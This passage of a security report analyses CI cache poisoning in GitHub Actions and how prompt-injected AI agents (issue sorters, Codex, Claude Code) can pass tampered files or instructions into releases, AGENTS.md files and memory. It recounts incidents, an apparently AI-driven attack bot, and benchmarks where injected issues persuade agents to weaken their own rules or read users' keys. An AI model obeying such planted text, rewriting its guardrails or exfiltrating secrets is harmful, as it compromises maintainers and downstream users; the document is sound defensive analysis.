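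Attackers had already exploited the cache by then. In December 2024, the release workflow of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, restored a poisoned cache and built two releases that contained a cryptocurrency miner, according to Houwing. In April 2026, *github actions is the weakest link* (2026) listed "a cache that crosses trust boundaries silently" among the features that recurred in attacks, and its author saw no sign that any of them would go away. The TanStack attack came two weeks later, and GitHub changed the cache 46 days after that.

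### What changed on June 26

GitHub has published two versions of the June rule, and they differ slightly. In the announcement, GitHub says a run gets a read-only cache credential when two conditions are both true:

- Someone other than a repository collaborator can trigger the event that started the run.
- The run takes its context and its cache scope from the default branch.

GitHub's reference page lists seven triggers that can write to the default-branch cache: `push` (somebody adds commits), `schedule`, `workflow_dispatch` (somebody starts the workflow by hand), `repository_dispatch` (an outside program starts it), `delete`, `registry_package` and `page_build`. Every other event that resolves to the default branch has read-only access to that cache.

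The list is the safer way to write the rule, because any trigger GitHub adds later will be read-only by default. The two versions could differ on `workflow_run`, which starts one workflow after another has finished. The announcement mentions this trigger only where the chain began with a pull request from a fork, whereas the reference page treats it as read-only without qualification. A team planning around the rule should probably assume the stricter version.

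The restriction applies to the credential, which matters because hostile code in a job can bypass the standard caching step. A rule that only changed that step's behavior would protect against little more than accidents.

Runs with a read-only credential can still restore cache entries. If one tries to save an entry, GitHub refuses the write, puts a warning in the workflow's log, and lets the job continue. Some projects run slightly slower because their workflows can no longer fill their own caches. GitHub suggests having a trusted workflow, such as a build that runs on every push to the default branch, keep the cache up to date for the others.

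### The cache-mode setting

The June rule treats all runs with the same trigger alike, but a team can use `cache-mode` to restrict a particular workflow or job. Gooding (2026) reported on September 16 that the setting was available, in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*.

GitHub had explained the design months earlier in a public discussion, while it was still asking for comments. The setting has three values. `write` leaves cache access unchanged, `read` lets a job restore entries but not save them, and `none` removes all access. A job's setting overrides its workflow's. Under `read` or `none`, the job's credential carries the restriction and the cache service enforces it, so no step or script in the job can bypass it.

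In that design the default is `write`, so existing workflows behave as before until somebody edits them. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that GitHub's new measures will be effective only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use them. This is right about `cache-mode` but too pessimistic about the June rule, which applies without anyone having to adopt it.

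A team can apply the setting to the agent's job, where `read` or `none` stops the agent from writing to the cache, or to the release job, where `none` stops the release from reading it. Cline blocked those reads by removing its caching steps, but `none` is safer because it also prevents the job from restoring a cache by accident when a language's setup step changes its defaults.

### Safer checkout and the December default

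Two other changes affect whether a stranger's code runs at all. Security researchers call the classic mistake a "pwn request". Houwing describes it as a `pull_request_target` workflow that checks out code from a fork, copying it onto the runner, and then runs it. TanStack's benchmark job did this.

In June, GitHub introduced safer defaults for its standard checkout step. It planned to start enforcing them in older versions on July 16, but says it changed that date on July 15. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, Ose and Steindler (2026) present the changes GitHub made in those months as a way to disrupt attackers' techniques. The safer defaults do little for an issue-sorting agent, though, because a stranger's text reaches the agent through the issue, and the job may never check out any code except the project's own.

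The larger change is to the trigger itself. In September, *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) described new execution protections that let administrators decide who and what can start a workflow. Previously, anyone who could write to a repository could generally run its workflows. As part of these protections, GitHub decided to block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories, starting November 2.

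On November 2, the day enforcement was due to begin, GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) postponed it to December 2 and scheduled two-hour trials for November 9 and 16. Affected workflows would fail with an error message during the trials, to alert maintainers who had missed the announcement. It is still unconfirmed whether permanent enforcement began as planned.

Maintainers can keep the trigger by explicitly allowing it, either generally or for particular workflow files. Those who run an agent to review pull requests have a reason to do so. An ordinary run for a pull request from a fork gets no secrets, as Houwing explains, and an agent usually needs a secret to pay for its language model. The projects that override the December default may therefore include a fair number that run agents on strangers' pull requests, though the June rule would still apply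 to them.

### Who can write to the cache now

The table below shows how the rules apply to an agent, depending on how it is started. The answers about cache writes are based on GitHub's list of triggers, and those about `cache-mode` are based on the design in GitHub's discussion.

| What starts the agent | Can it write to the default-branch cache by default? | Does `cache-mode` change that? |
|---|---|---|
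| A stranger's issue | No, although GitHub doesn't name this event | No, but `none` also stops it reading |
| A pull request from a fork, ordinary trigger | No, it has a separate cache | No, but `read` or `none` also stops it writing to the separate cache |
| A pull request from a fork, `pull_request_target` | No | No, but `none` also stops it reading |
| A collaborator's comment | No | No, but `none` also stops it reading |
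| A schedule | Yes | Yes, `read` or `none` stops it |
| Manual dispatch on the default branch | Yes | Yes, `read` or `none` stops it |

It's safe to infer that a workflow triggered by a stranger's new issue can only read the cache, although GitHub's examples of read-only events include issue comments and not new issues. A new issue isn't one of the seven triggers that can write, and anyone can open one in a public repository, so it is read-only under both versions of the rule.

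A pull request that uses the ordinary trigger gets its own cache, which only later runs of the same pull request can restore. An agent that reviews the pull request can write anything to this cache without affecting the main branch. This was also true before June.

GitHub sets cache access by the type of event, regardless of who caused it, so a workflow triggered by the lead maintainer's comment gets the same read-only credential as one triggered by a stranger's. This is sensible where agents are involved, because even when a trustworthy maintainer asks an agent to look into an issue, the agent will read the whole thread, including what strangers wrote there.

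For the first four rows, it is unclear whether declaring `write` can restore write access, for example in a workflow that starts on a new issue. Under the June rule, that workflow can't write, and the natural reading is that `cache-mode` can only take access away. But GitHub's proposal describes `write` as something a trusted job can explicitly choose, and doesn't explain how this combines with a restriction on the trigger. GitHub has presumably ruled out restoring write access to an outsider's run, since that would defeat the purpose of the June rule. A team that relies on this can check its own logs for the refusal warning.

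### Would the June rule have protected Cline and TanStack?

It would have stopped the cache step in both cases.

Because a new issue triggered Cline's agent, under the June rule its job could have read the cached packages that the nightly release used but could not have added any to the cache. A stranger could still have misled the agent, run programs on its machine and stolen the model's API key. If the npm token leaked through the cache, as seems likely, the rule would have prevented the unauthorized release.

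TanStack's benchmark job used `pull_request_target`, one of the triggers that had been getting write access, according to GitHub's announcement. The rule would have kept the false entry out of the cache whether it came from an ordinary save or from hostile code writing directly, since a read-only credential stops both.

The December default might have stopped the TanStack attack even earlier, by preventing the benchmark from starting. But the maintainers used that trigger on purpose and believed they had made it safe, so they might well have put it on the list of exceptions. The June rule doesn't depend on maintainers recognizing that a workflow is dangerous, which TanStack's maintainers failed to do.

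Neither change limits what false files can do once inside a release job, so a harmful package that arrives by another route could do as much damage as before.

### GitLab's division by branch

Unlike GitHub, the competing platform GitLab by default keeps one set of caches for protected branches (branches that only certain people can change) and another for all other branches. A contributor's experimental branch therefore can't supply cached files to a release that runs on a protected branch.

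GitHub also separates caches by branch, and its default branch can't restore entries from other branches, so the two platforms give similar protection against code on an unreviewed branch.

Neither arrangement separates an issue-sorting agent from a nightly release on the same branch, and neither does Nx Cloud's division by branch. GitHub's June rule separates them because it divides caches by trigger as well as by branch. A GitLab team with the same two jobs would need another way to keep the agent's cache out of the release, and the simplest is to run the release without a cache.

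### Trusted triggers, untrusted text

Normally, only someone with rights in the repository or GitHub's own scheduler can set off the seven triggers on GitHub's list. The trigger was a good test of trust when a workflow did only what its file specified. For example, a scheduled job that runs the project's own scripts has the same integrity level as the people who wrote them.

The trigger determines who started an agent's run but not whose text will influence it. An agent that sorts each issue as it arrives can't write to the default-branch cache. If the team reschedules it to sort the day's issues at midnight, it can write to that cache, even though it reads the same strangers' text. In Biba's terms, GitHub fixes the run's integrity level when it starts, whereas the low-water-mark policy would lower it as soon as the agent read the first issue.

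The same applies when a maintainer starts an agent by hand and points it at a bug report. The maintainer has approved the task but probably hasn't checked every page the agent will read.

GitHub partly acknowledges this. Besides restricting triggers, it advises teams to allow cache writes only from workflows they have hardened against attack, and suggests limiting which workflows can modify the cache by requiring approval through its deployment protection rules. It recommends running agents through its Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in October, rather than wiring a "naked" agent into an ordinary workflow, and still setting `cache-mode: none` as an extra precaution. This is good advice, and it delays a scheduled agent only by the time needed to download its packages.

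The rule also restricts only new writes. GitHub's announcement doesn't mention deleting entries that outsiders' runs had already written. GitHub removes an entry after seven days without use, so most old ones will be gone, but a nightly job that restores the same entry keeps it from expiring as long as the key matches and the cache has room. A team that gave an agent write access before June 26 should clear its caches once, if it hasn't already.

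Anyone who can open a pull request can still read the main branch's caches, so a credential that ends up in a cached folder is effectively public in a public repository. This is another instance of Lampson's problem, which the June rule was not meant to solve.

The December default doesn't cover private or internal repositories, or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. The exemption for private repositories is defensible because strangers can't open pull requests there. It is harder to defend for a large company whose contractors and junior staff can open pull requests on code they aren't allowed to release. The June rule has no published exemption for private repositories, but GitHub lists only its main service and its data residency version as having received it.

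### What maintainers asked for

GitHub's discussion about cache isolation drew a dozen comments and about as many replies. Most commenters liked the direction, and their objections were about how far it goes.

The most substantial comment is about GitHub's own example of a release job, which sets `cache-mode` to `write`. The commenter pointed out that a nightly build with write access, which is common and probably what the team wants, could still poison such a release. The commenter wanted the guidance to advise against caching in publishing jobs, in line with SLSA Level 3, and suggested that npm's tool should warn anyone who publishes a package after restoring a cache.

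This criticism is fair, because `write` is meant for jobs that fill the cache for others, and a release job has no particular need to do that. GitHub's CodeQL documentation gives better advice, which is to avoid caches in sensitive workflows such as releases. If a team must use a cache there, it should check the restored contents, use short-lived keys that belong to a single workflow, and sign entries and verify the signatures.

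Another participant, who described cache access as "an execution authority surface", wanted the platform to show each run's cache access before the run starts and record that access afterward. Someone else had removed caching from their project long ago because the time saved wasn't worth the danger, and now stores reusable files as releases that nobody can alter. A few were impatient, and one wrote that GitHub should have fixed the problem "yesterday".

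GitHub anticipated part of this in the post that opened the discussion. It said it wanted to close the gap without breaking existing workflows, so it made the setting voluntary. GitHub also conceded that administrators would need a way to make `read` the default across an organization and to list the repositories or workflows allowed to declare `write`, but it left that out of the first phase to get the basic setting right. Until such a policy exists, anyone who can get a change to the workflow file merged can lift the restriction. If an agent proposes that change, the reviewer has to notice one altered word to catch it.

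In June, GitHub changed the default for every repository on its main service, which gave the impatient commenters much of what they wanted. The proposal had described the old rule as current and offered only an optional setting. GitHub accepted that some workflows would lose their caching because of the change.

### Finding out who wrote an entry

A team that suspects a poisoned cache needs to know which run wrote the entry. It is unclear whether GitHub's audit log, the searchable record of an organization's administrative and security events, includes cache writes. The caching reference page mentions only a warning in the run's own log when GitHub refuses a write, which is less worrying than a write that succeeds.

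In the discussion, GitHub asked whether to show `cache-mode` in run summaries, its API or audit logs, so it had evidently not decided when it wrote the proposal. Even if GitHub showed it in all three, `cache-mode` would tell readers what a job was allowed to do, not what the job wrote.

Two commenters asked for workflows to show where each cache entry came from when they restore it, which would be more useful. A third wanted GitHub's signed attestations to label as "poisoned" any workflow that had read a cache entry. That label would be wrong for the great majority of builds, but the underlying idea is sound. A package's provenance record could state whether the build restored a cache, and users could then decide how much that mattered. Investigators currently have to trace an entry's origin from timestamps, which works only if a single run fits.

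## How common is the pattern, and how strong is the evidence?

There seem to be only two detailed public examples of the exact pattern, in which an outsider misleads an AI agent and the agent's job passes false files to a release through a shared cache. The first is from Cline, where an attacker probably used it. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 11, 2026) describes the second. Worty and Madder report that they started from the agent that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex repository and, partly through cache poisoning, gained control over what OpenAI could publish as its Codex npm package. They thank OpenAI for letting them disclose it.

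The same weakness has a slightly longer record in systems without an agent. Attackers used a poisoned cache against Ultralytics in December 2024 and against TanStack in May 2026, and a researcher used one to take a credential from Angular in December 2025. The cases are few either because the pattern is rare or because people seldom notice it, and nobody has published good enough data to tell which.

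### From a test workflow to Angular's bot

On December 10, 2025, the Angular team merged a small test workflow into a repository of supporting tools. The workflow mainly printed some details of each pull request. Its token was read-only and it used no secrets, but a mistake in it let anyone run commands on its runner by opening a pull request. Khan's automated search flagged the mistake.

Khan used the workflow to plant false packages in the repository's cache. A scheduled job that updates Angular's dependencies restored them, and the next day Khan received the access token of angular-robot, the team's bot account. This happened in the live repository, which proves that a job with almost no permissions could reach a credential through the cache.

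What an attacker could have done with the token is less certain. In the main Angular repository, the bot could change labels but not code, though it also opened pull requests to update dependencies. Angular's automation normally cancelled a reviewer's approval if somebody changed a pull request afterward, but it made an exception for this bot. Khan argued that an attacker could exploit the exception to get a harmful change merged, then obtain a key with administrative rights over the main repository. Khan modelled these steps but did not carry them out. They depended on a maintainer merging an approved request without looking at it again, which is plausible but untested.

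Google, which maintains Angular, accepted the argument. It disabled the workflow the day after Khan's report, marked the bug as fixed on December 21, and later paid $31,337 for what it classified as a supply chain compromise of a flagship project.

### An AI agent as the attacker

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked the workflows of several well-known open-source projects. According to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026), the account called itself an "autonomous security research agent", and StepSecurity's co-founder Varun Sharma disclosed the campaign.

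People often mention the campaign alongside the Cline and TanStack attacks, but it does not seem to have involved caches. AppSec Adventures' *hackerbot-claw* (2026) summarizes StepSecurity's report and lists five techniques. Four ran the attacker's commands directly in a workflow, and the fifth planted instructions for AI code reviewers based on Claude. Robinson's *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026), an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, does not mention caches in its attack patterns or its long list of recommended fixes.

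In the worst incident, an attacker targeted Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. Cipriani explains in *GitHub Actions is a trap* that the job running the outsider's code had a repository credential on the same machine, because GitHub's standard checkout step leaves one there by default. Execution isolation had failed, so the attacker didn't need a cache. Trivy's maintainers later removed the vulnerable part of the workflow.

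On March 19, attackers published a version of Trivy that stole credentials. LiteLLM, a tool for calling language models, ran Trivy in the same automated system that published its releases, so the malicious version stole its publishing key. Cipriani estimates that credential stealers reached about fifty other projects within a month. LiteLLM's publishing system relied on a tool it had downloaded, much as TanStack's release relied on its cache, but in LiteLLM's case the malicious files came from a supplier.

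The accounts also disagree about the campaign's size. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts seven techniques and 14 pull requests against six projects, and confirms that the attacker's code ran in three repositories. It is also unclear to what extent the attacker was an AI. Cohen calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous", and Cipriani says it may have been a person using that name. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes a throwaway account that had tried the same injection technique on a New Relic test repository a month earlier. That account may have belonged to a person preparing the campaign.

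Bargury found that the account behind Cline's January issue had also probed a New Relic test repository at about the same time. This is the closest thing to a link between hackerbot-claw and a cache attack, but it could be a coincidence, since a public test repository attracts people who want to test things.

Datadog, one of the targets, gives a more encouraging account. It uses language models to screen nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and found the bot's attempts on two of its public repositories. The company says the campaign showed that its existing controls worked and led it to add more.

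The table compares Angular and Trivy with the build caches in storage buckets that Nx warned about in 2025.

| | Angular | Trivy | Bucket caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could start the job? | Anyone who opened a pull request | Anyone who opened a pull request | Anyone who opened a pull request |
| What state was shared? | The cache of a supporting repository | None was needed | A bucket that reviewed and unreviewed builds both used |
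| Which privileged process read it? | A scheduled job with a bot's token | None, because the attacked job held a credential | Main-branch and production builds |
| Did an attacker use it? | No, a researcher took the token and modelled the rest | Yes | No attack on record |
| What was the repair? | Google disabled the workflow | The maintainers removed the vulnerable part of the workflow | Nx advises letting only reviewed branches write to the shared cache |

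### How many repositories are exposed?

No academic study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many repositories let an agent, or any job an outsider can start, write to a cache that a release reads. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2024) investigated caches shared across trust boundaries, but it predates the current wave of agents. Later studies measure parts of the problem.

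*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how common the pattern is. The researchers collected 13,392 workflows that used an AI component, from 10,792 repositories. They wrote a program that traces text from strangers into a model's instructions, and from the model's answers into later commands. The program reported 519 vulnerable workflows, and the researchers reviewed each by hand. They judged 496 exploitable, in 440 repositories, or about 4% of the repositories sampled. The rate for GitHub as a whole must be far lower, because most repositories don't run AI in their workflows.

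The 4% measures how often a stranger can influence an AI component, which is only the first step of the pattern. Wang and colleagues excluded conventional cache poisoning, and their program did not check for caches that the vulnerable job shared with a release. In 393 of the 496 cases, the component simply sent a prompt to a model and returned text, so there was no agent with a shell. The danger in most of those cases was that a later script would use the model's answer carelessly. Shell commands or other tools were reachable in 307 cases.

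The researchers also decided what was exploitable mainly by reading the workflows, and few maintainers have confirmed their findings. By publication, the researchers had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. OpenAI had acknowledged a report about Codex's issue-labelling workflow.

The study came out in May, a month before GitHub restricted cache writes. In 86% of the confirmed cases, the stranger's text came from an issue, so many of these workflows have probably lost the cache write access needed to poison a release. But one flaw was in Google's official example of a workflow that sorts issues with its Gemini agent. That workflow runs on a schedule, and scheduled runs keep their cache write access by default. Google has fixed the example, but projects that copied the old version may still be using it.

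The 4% and the 23% of release jobs that used a cache in Hasan and colleagues' sample are a poor basis for estimating how many repositories with AI workflows are exposed. Multiplying them gives about 1%, but the two samples are different, projects that run agents may cache more than others, and a release is at risk only if its job looks for a cache entry that the agent's job can write.

Most research on caching has been about speed, so it rarely covers who wrote a cache entry. *Cache-Related Smells in GitLab CI/CD* (2026) lists GitLab's separate cache for protected branches as a misconfiguration, except in certain cases, because keeping two caches uses more disk space and makes jobs less likely to find the files they need in the cache. A developer who followed this advice without considering security could remove the separation that keeps unreviewed files out of a release.

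### Why scanner counts vary so much

Companies often make their own estimates of how common the pattern is by running a scanner over many repositories, but the result depends heavily on which scanner they use. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compares nine scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. For weaknesses in artifact integrity, a category that includes cache poisoning, poutine flagged 30 workflows (about 1%) and zizmor flagged 1,969 (72%).

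The researchers also labelled 54 workflows by hand and found such a weakness in six. They chose the workflows for variety, so the proportion doesn't apply to the rest. The category is also much broader than shared caches and includes, for example, unverified downloads.

Neither scanner was very accurate. Across the seven kinds of weakness that both look for, poutine found only 11% of the weaknesses researchers had confirmed, and 57% of its findings were correct. Zizmor found 59% of the confirmed weaknesses, but only 23% of its findings were correct. A broad scanner is a reasonable choice for a team that has time to check each warning, but its raw total is a poor estimate of how many projects are at risk.

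### How often do attackers try?

*GitInject* (2026) tests eleven prompt injection scenarios by running real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories, with agents from four AI providers. The tests are good evidence of which attacks can work under GitHub's actual rules, but they don't show how often attackers try them.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 24 addressed an agent that the project itself ran, most often one that sorts issues. The attackers wanted the agent's secrets in 19 cases, help with some side job in 16, and a false verdict in 8. The study does not list cache tampering as a goal.

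This is much more careful work than a scanner count. A classifier had labelled 1,019 of the items remaining near the end of the process as attacks. The researchers examined each one and confirmed only 32. They found the other 11 among items that the classifier had labelled as something else. Both researchers work for the security company Radware, but they have released their tool and all their findings, so others can check them.

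Still, the total leaves out the attacks that matter most here. The study counts only hidden text, and the instruction in Cline's January issue was in the visible title. The TanStack attack wouldn't count either, because it used code instead of instructions to an agent. Coverage is also thin before June 2026, when the researchers' complete collection begins, because they relied on GH Archive for earlier months. By August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% of the issues they collected themselves. One in 3.3 million is therefore a minimum for hidden-text attacks alone.

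### Who produces the evidence

Much of the public record comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks. StepSecurity flagged Cline's unauthorized release, reported on TanStack's, and disclosed hackerbot-claw. InfoQ and AppSec Adventures drew on StepSecurity's account of hackerbot-claw, so they don't independently confirm it. Carta's account of the TanStack attack and Worty and Madder's report on Codex both promote the same scanning product.

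The main incidents have support from people with no reason to exaggerate them. Cline and TanStack both published embarrassing postmortems, and Google paid for Khan's report after examining it. Commercial interest is a bigger problem for general claims about how many projects are at risk, because no victim can confirm them.

Researchers' incentives also affect which cases become public. Khan tells other bug hunters to take a flaw as far as the rules allow, and says that merely showing that code could run at Angular would have earned nothing. This produces unusually convincing reports, but mostly about famous projects that pay rewards. Attackers target a wider range of projects. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, but 20 were in repositories with at most 26 GitHub stars. Eleven of those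 20 were bait that one account had planted in its own repositories. Attackers may therefore target flaws in small projects that researchers never report.

Cache poisoning is also easy to miss. trackr.live reports that GitHub's audit log records when somebody deletes a cache entry through GitHub's API but has no documented event for saving one. Unused entries soon expire, so a team that becomes suspicious a month later may have nothing left to examine. The attacks on Cline and TanStack both made release runs fail, which a more careful attacker might have avoided. There have probably been more cases than the known ones, but it is impossible to say how many more.

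Ose and Steindler, writing for GitHub, call poisoned caches "a common path attackers have used" to get from a minor flaw to release credentials. GitHub doesn't appear to have published a count of these attacks, though it is in a better position than anyone else to know how common they are, because it runs the cache service and may be able to see which runs write each entry and which restore it.

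## What other state outlives an agent's run?

GitHub's June rule covers only its cache service. An agent can also leave false content in an artifact, on a machine that later jobs reuse, in a project's files, in a package store, or in notes for its own next run. Biba's rule applies to all of these, so for each one a team can ask who can write it, who reads it later, and what the reader checks.

| State | Who writes it | Who reads it later | What the reader checks, unless the team adds something |
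|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The agent's job | A job that can change the repository | Whatever the workflow's author programmed |
| Reused machine | Any job that runs on it | The next job | Nothing |
| Project files and settings | The agent, as it edits code | The developer's editor, shell and build tools | Nothing |
| Package store on the developer's machine | Installs that the agent runs | Installs in other projects | A content hash, if the lockfile has one |
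| Instruction file or memory | An earlier session | A later session, perhaps with more rights | Usually nothing |

### Artifacts that carry an agent's proposals

An artifact makes the handover between two jobs explicit, but the second job still receives whatever the first one put in it. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security nonprofit, uses the term "artifact poisoning" for malicious content that gets into a build's artifacts, often through a shared cache. An agent can poison an artifact without a shared cache, because its own job produces the artifact.

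In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent only queues its proposed changes, and fixed checks determine which ones go through. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the queue is a file that the workflow passes as an artifact from the agent's read-only job to a separate job with permission to make the changes. By default, the second job rejects every request that targets another repository, but the workflow's author can list other repositories to allow.

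Before any of this takes effect, another job scans the agent's output for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the scan is on by default for workflows that use these proposed outputs, and if it breaks down, none of them are applied. But the default scanner uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent might well mislead the scanner too. A team can choose a different engine or add conventional scanning tools.

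The checks also can't verify whether a well-formed comment is true. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

GitHub has had to repair this handover. According to the specification's history, one change made the privileged job keep only the fields the workflow declared and work out the details of uploaded files itself, instead of accepting what the agent's job reported. The same change stopped the agent from freely naming an existing comment by its ID. GitHub later restored that ability, but only for comments on a list the workflow's author provides. Any team with a similar handover should have the privileged job compute whatever it can for itself.

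### Reused machines and container images

GitHub's standard hosted runners start clean, but many organizations run jobs on their own machines and reuse them between jobs. OWASP warns that anyone who can start a workflow on such a machine has access to its environment, so it advises against storing sensitive data there.

Files left behind by an agent's job can also compromise later jobs. If the agent's job replaces a compiler or changes a tool's settings, the next job on that machine will use the altered version. The files stay on the machine without a save or restore step that a platform could restrict, so neither the June rule nor `cache-mode` has any effect. A team can delete the machine after each job, which is close to what SLSA's Level 3 requires, or at least keep separate machines for agents and releases.

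Container images are easier to check because each has a content hash. By default, GitHub Agentic Workflows pulls its images from a registry every time, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*. This relies on the registry to supply the right image. With the alternative setting, it never contacts the registry and accepts a local image only if its hash exactly matches the recorded one, so somebody must have recorded the right hash.

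The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex passes state from a setup phase to an agent phase in the same container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the setup phase has network access and installs the project's packages, and that Codex removes any secrets before the agent starts. The agent works offline by default. Data flows from the more privileged phase to the less privileged one, which Biba's rule allows. The setup phase still needs trustworthy input, because a malicious package could run there while the secrets are available.

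Rebuilding a container can also leave more state behind than users expect. OpenAI's example container for developers stores command history and Codex's configuration outside the container so that they survive a rebuild. A developer who rebuilds the container after a suspected attack therefore has to clear the folders that hold them as well.

### Project files that a developer's tools run

An agent on a developer's own computer needs write access to the project folder. The developer then opens the same folder with an editor, a shell and build tools, which all run with the developer's full rights. Some of these tools automatically run code from the folder. For example, Git can run a script, called a hook, whenever somebody commits a change.

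Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the local version of OpenAI's Codex both deal with this by leaving the project folder writable but protecting certain paths inside it. The table lists the defaults that Anthropic documented in October 2026 and OpenAI documented in June.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No | Yes |
| Where can sandboxed commands write? | The working folder, a temporary folder for each user, and any folders the developer has added | The current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp` |
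| What can't they change there? | Most of Claude Code's own settings, hooks and skills; shell startup files; editor settings; Git's hooks and configuration | `.git`, and the `.agents` and `.codex` folders where they exist |
| Can they use the network? | Only after approval of each new domain | No |

Anthropic's list of protected paths is longer, and developers can't exempt individual paths from it without turning off file isolation altogether. Anthropic protects these files because a command that could edit them might give itself more permissions, or add a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox.

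But these protections apply only if a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, and the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and hooks run with the developer's full access. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. An organization can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

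Codex is safer by default because its sandbox is on and its network access is off, but its shorter list of read-only paths leaves editor settings writable. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes an option to make more of the project read-only, such as the folder that defines a development container.

Neither product protects ordinary build scripts, and it is hard to see how they could, because developers use the agents to edit such files. Anthropic warns of a related problem. If a developer exempts a tool from the sandbox and that tool takes its instructions from a project file, Claude can write the file and then run the tool with the developer's full access. A build script changed by the agent gets the same access when the developer runs a build after the agent has finished. Developers should read an agent's changes to build scripts before running them, not just before merging them.

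Settings files in a repository raise a further problem because they may come from whoever wrote the code. Claude Code lets a developer forbid it from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox, but a settings file in the project could reverse that choice until Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.285. Where an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code also ignores repository settings that would loosen it, but still accepts rules that deny access. This is a sensible way to treat untrusted settings, since someone who can only add restrictions can do little harm beyond breaking the build.

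In September, GitHub added a similar threat, called workspace checkout spoofing, to the specification for Agentic Workflows. The agent can write to the project's workspace, and a tool server that holds a GitHub token later runs Git commands there. An agent could plant a folder that passes for a copy of a different repository, and the server might then run its commands in the wrong folder. The server now has to check a compiler-generated list of expected folders before it searches the workspace. GitHub notes that the agent still controls the content the server pushes, so someone has to review it as usual.

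Settings can also outlast the package that added them. *i handed claude code the keys*, a developer's blog post, describes a worm that added startup hooks for coding agents and editors to the projects it infected. Victims who removed the malicious package and cleared npm's cache still had the hooks, which ran the next time they opened the project. A developer's earlier decision to trust the folder offers little protection, because it was made before the hooks arrived and Anthropic says Claude Code saves it for each folder.

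### Package stores outside the sandbox

Package managers usually keep downloaded packages in a folder that all of a user's projects share. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't let commands write there by default, because the folder is normally outside the project. When an install fails for this reason, Anthropic recommends giving the sandbox write access to the specific folder the tool needs, which is better than running the tool outside the sandbox.

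It does create a shared cache on the developer's computer, though. The agent can change packages there, and the developer's next install in another project may use them. Whether anything detects the change depends on the package manager. If the lockfile contains a hash of each downloaded archive, the package manager can check the archives against those hashes. The hashes don't cover files already unpacked, so changes to those may go unnoticed.

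Anthropic warns against making folders writable if they contain programs that the user can run by name. A sandboxed command could replace such a program, and the developer or a system process might then run the replacement with rights that the agent lacks. It is safer to give the agent its own package store inside the project or the temporary folder, although some packages will then take up disk space twice and the first install will be slower.

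### Files of standing instructions

Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions before they start work. Codex's file, AGENTS.md, might explain how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* that Codex loads this file before anything else and treats it as trusted for the whole session. Vaughan also reports that NVIDIA's AI Red Team showed in April that a compromised dependency could write the file during a routine build and so influence every later Codex session in the repository.

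The security company Backslash found that a less privileged agent that reads untrusted text can leave instructions in AGENTS.md. A later Codex session may follow them before it starts its actual task, even if that task is unrelated to the earlier one. When Backslash tested Codex's non-interactive mode, the later session read the user's cloud keys or npm tokens without asking for approval. This is the same arrangement as Cline's shared cache, except that the stored content is text for a model instead of a program.

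Agents seem fairly easy to persuade to do this. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark of malicious GitHub issues that had an overall success rate of 79%. The rate was 84.7% for issues that tell the agent to weaken its own rules, for instance by rewriting AGENTS.md.

OpenAI's list of protected paths doesn't include AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's doesn't name CLAUDE.md, the equivalent for Claude Code. These omissions are understandable, because developers often ask an agent to update its own instructions. But they mean a team shouldn't rely on these files to restrain an agent that can edit them.

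Most teams keep instruction files in version control, so a privileged session can read the version on the main branch, which somebody has presumably reviewed, and ignore the copy in the working folder. GitHub Agentic Workflows is stricter about a workflow's configuration. It computes a hash of the configuration when it compiles the workflow and checks that hash before each run, stopping the workflow if the configuration has changed since compilation.

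### Memory in Copilot and GitHub Agentic Workflows

An agent's memory is a set of notes that it saves in one session and reads in another. In January, GitHub (2026) described a memory system for its assistant Copilot, starting with the coding agent, the command-line tool and code review. Each can use what the others have learned. This could save a lot of repeated work, but a code reviewer that learns from the coding agent is not fully independent when it reviews that agent's work.

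GitHub Agentic Workflows offers memory in two main forms, both of which a workflow's author has to turn on. GitHub's *Cache Memory* and GitHub's *Repo Memory* give these defaults:

| | Cache memory | Repo memory |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the notes? | In GitHub's cache service | On a separate Git branch |
| How long do they last? | 7 days | No limit |
| How large can they be? | 10 GB for the whole repository | 100 files of 100 KB each, with at most 10 KB of changes at a time |
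| Which file types can the agent save? | All | All |
| Is there a version history? | No | Yes |

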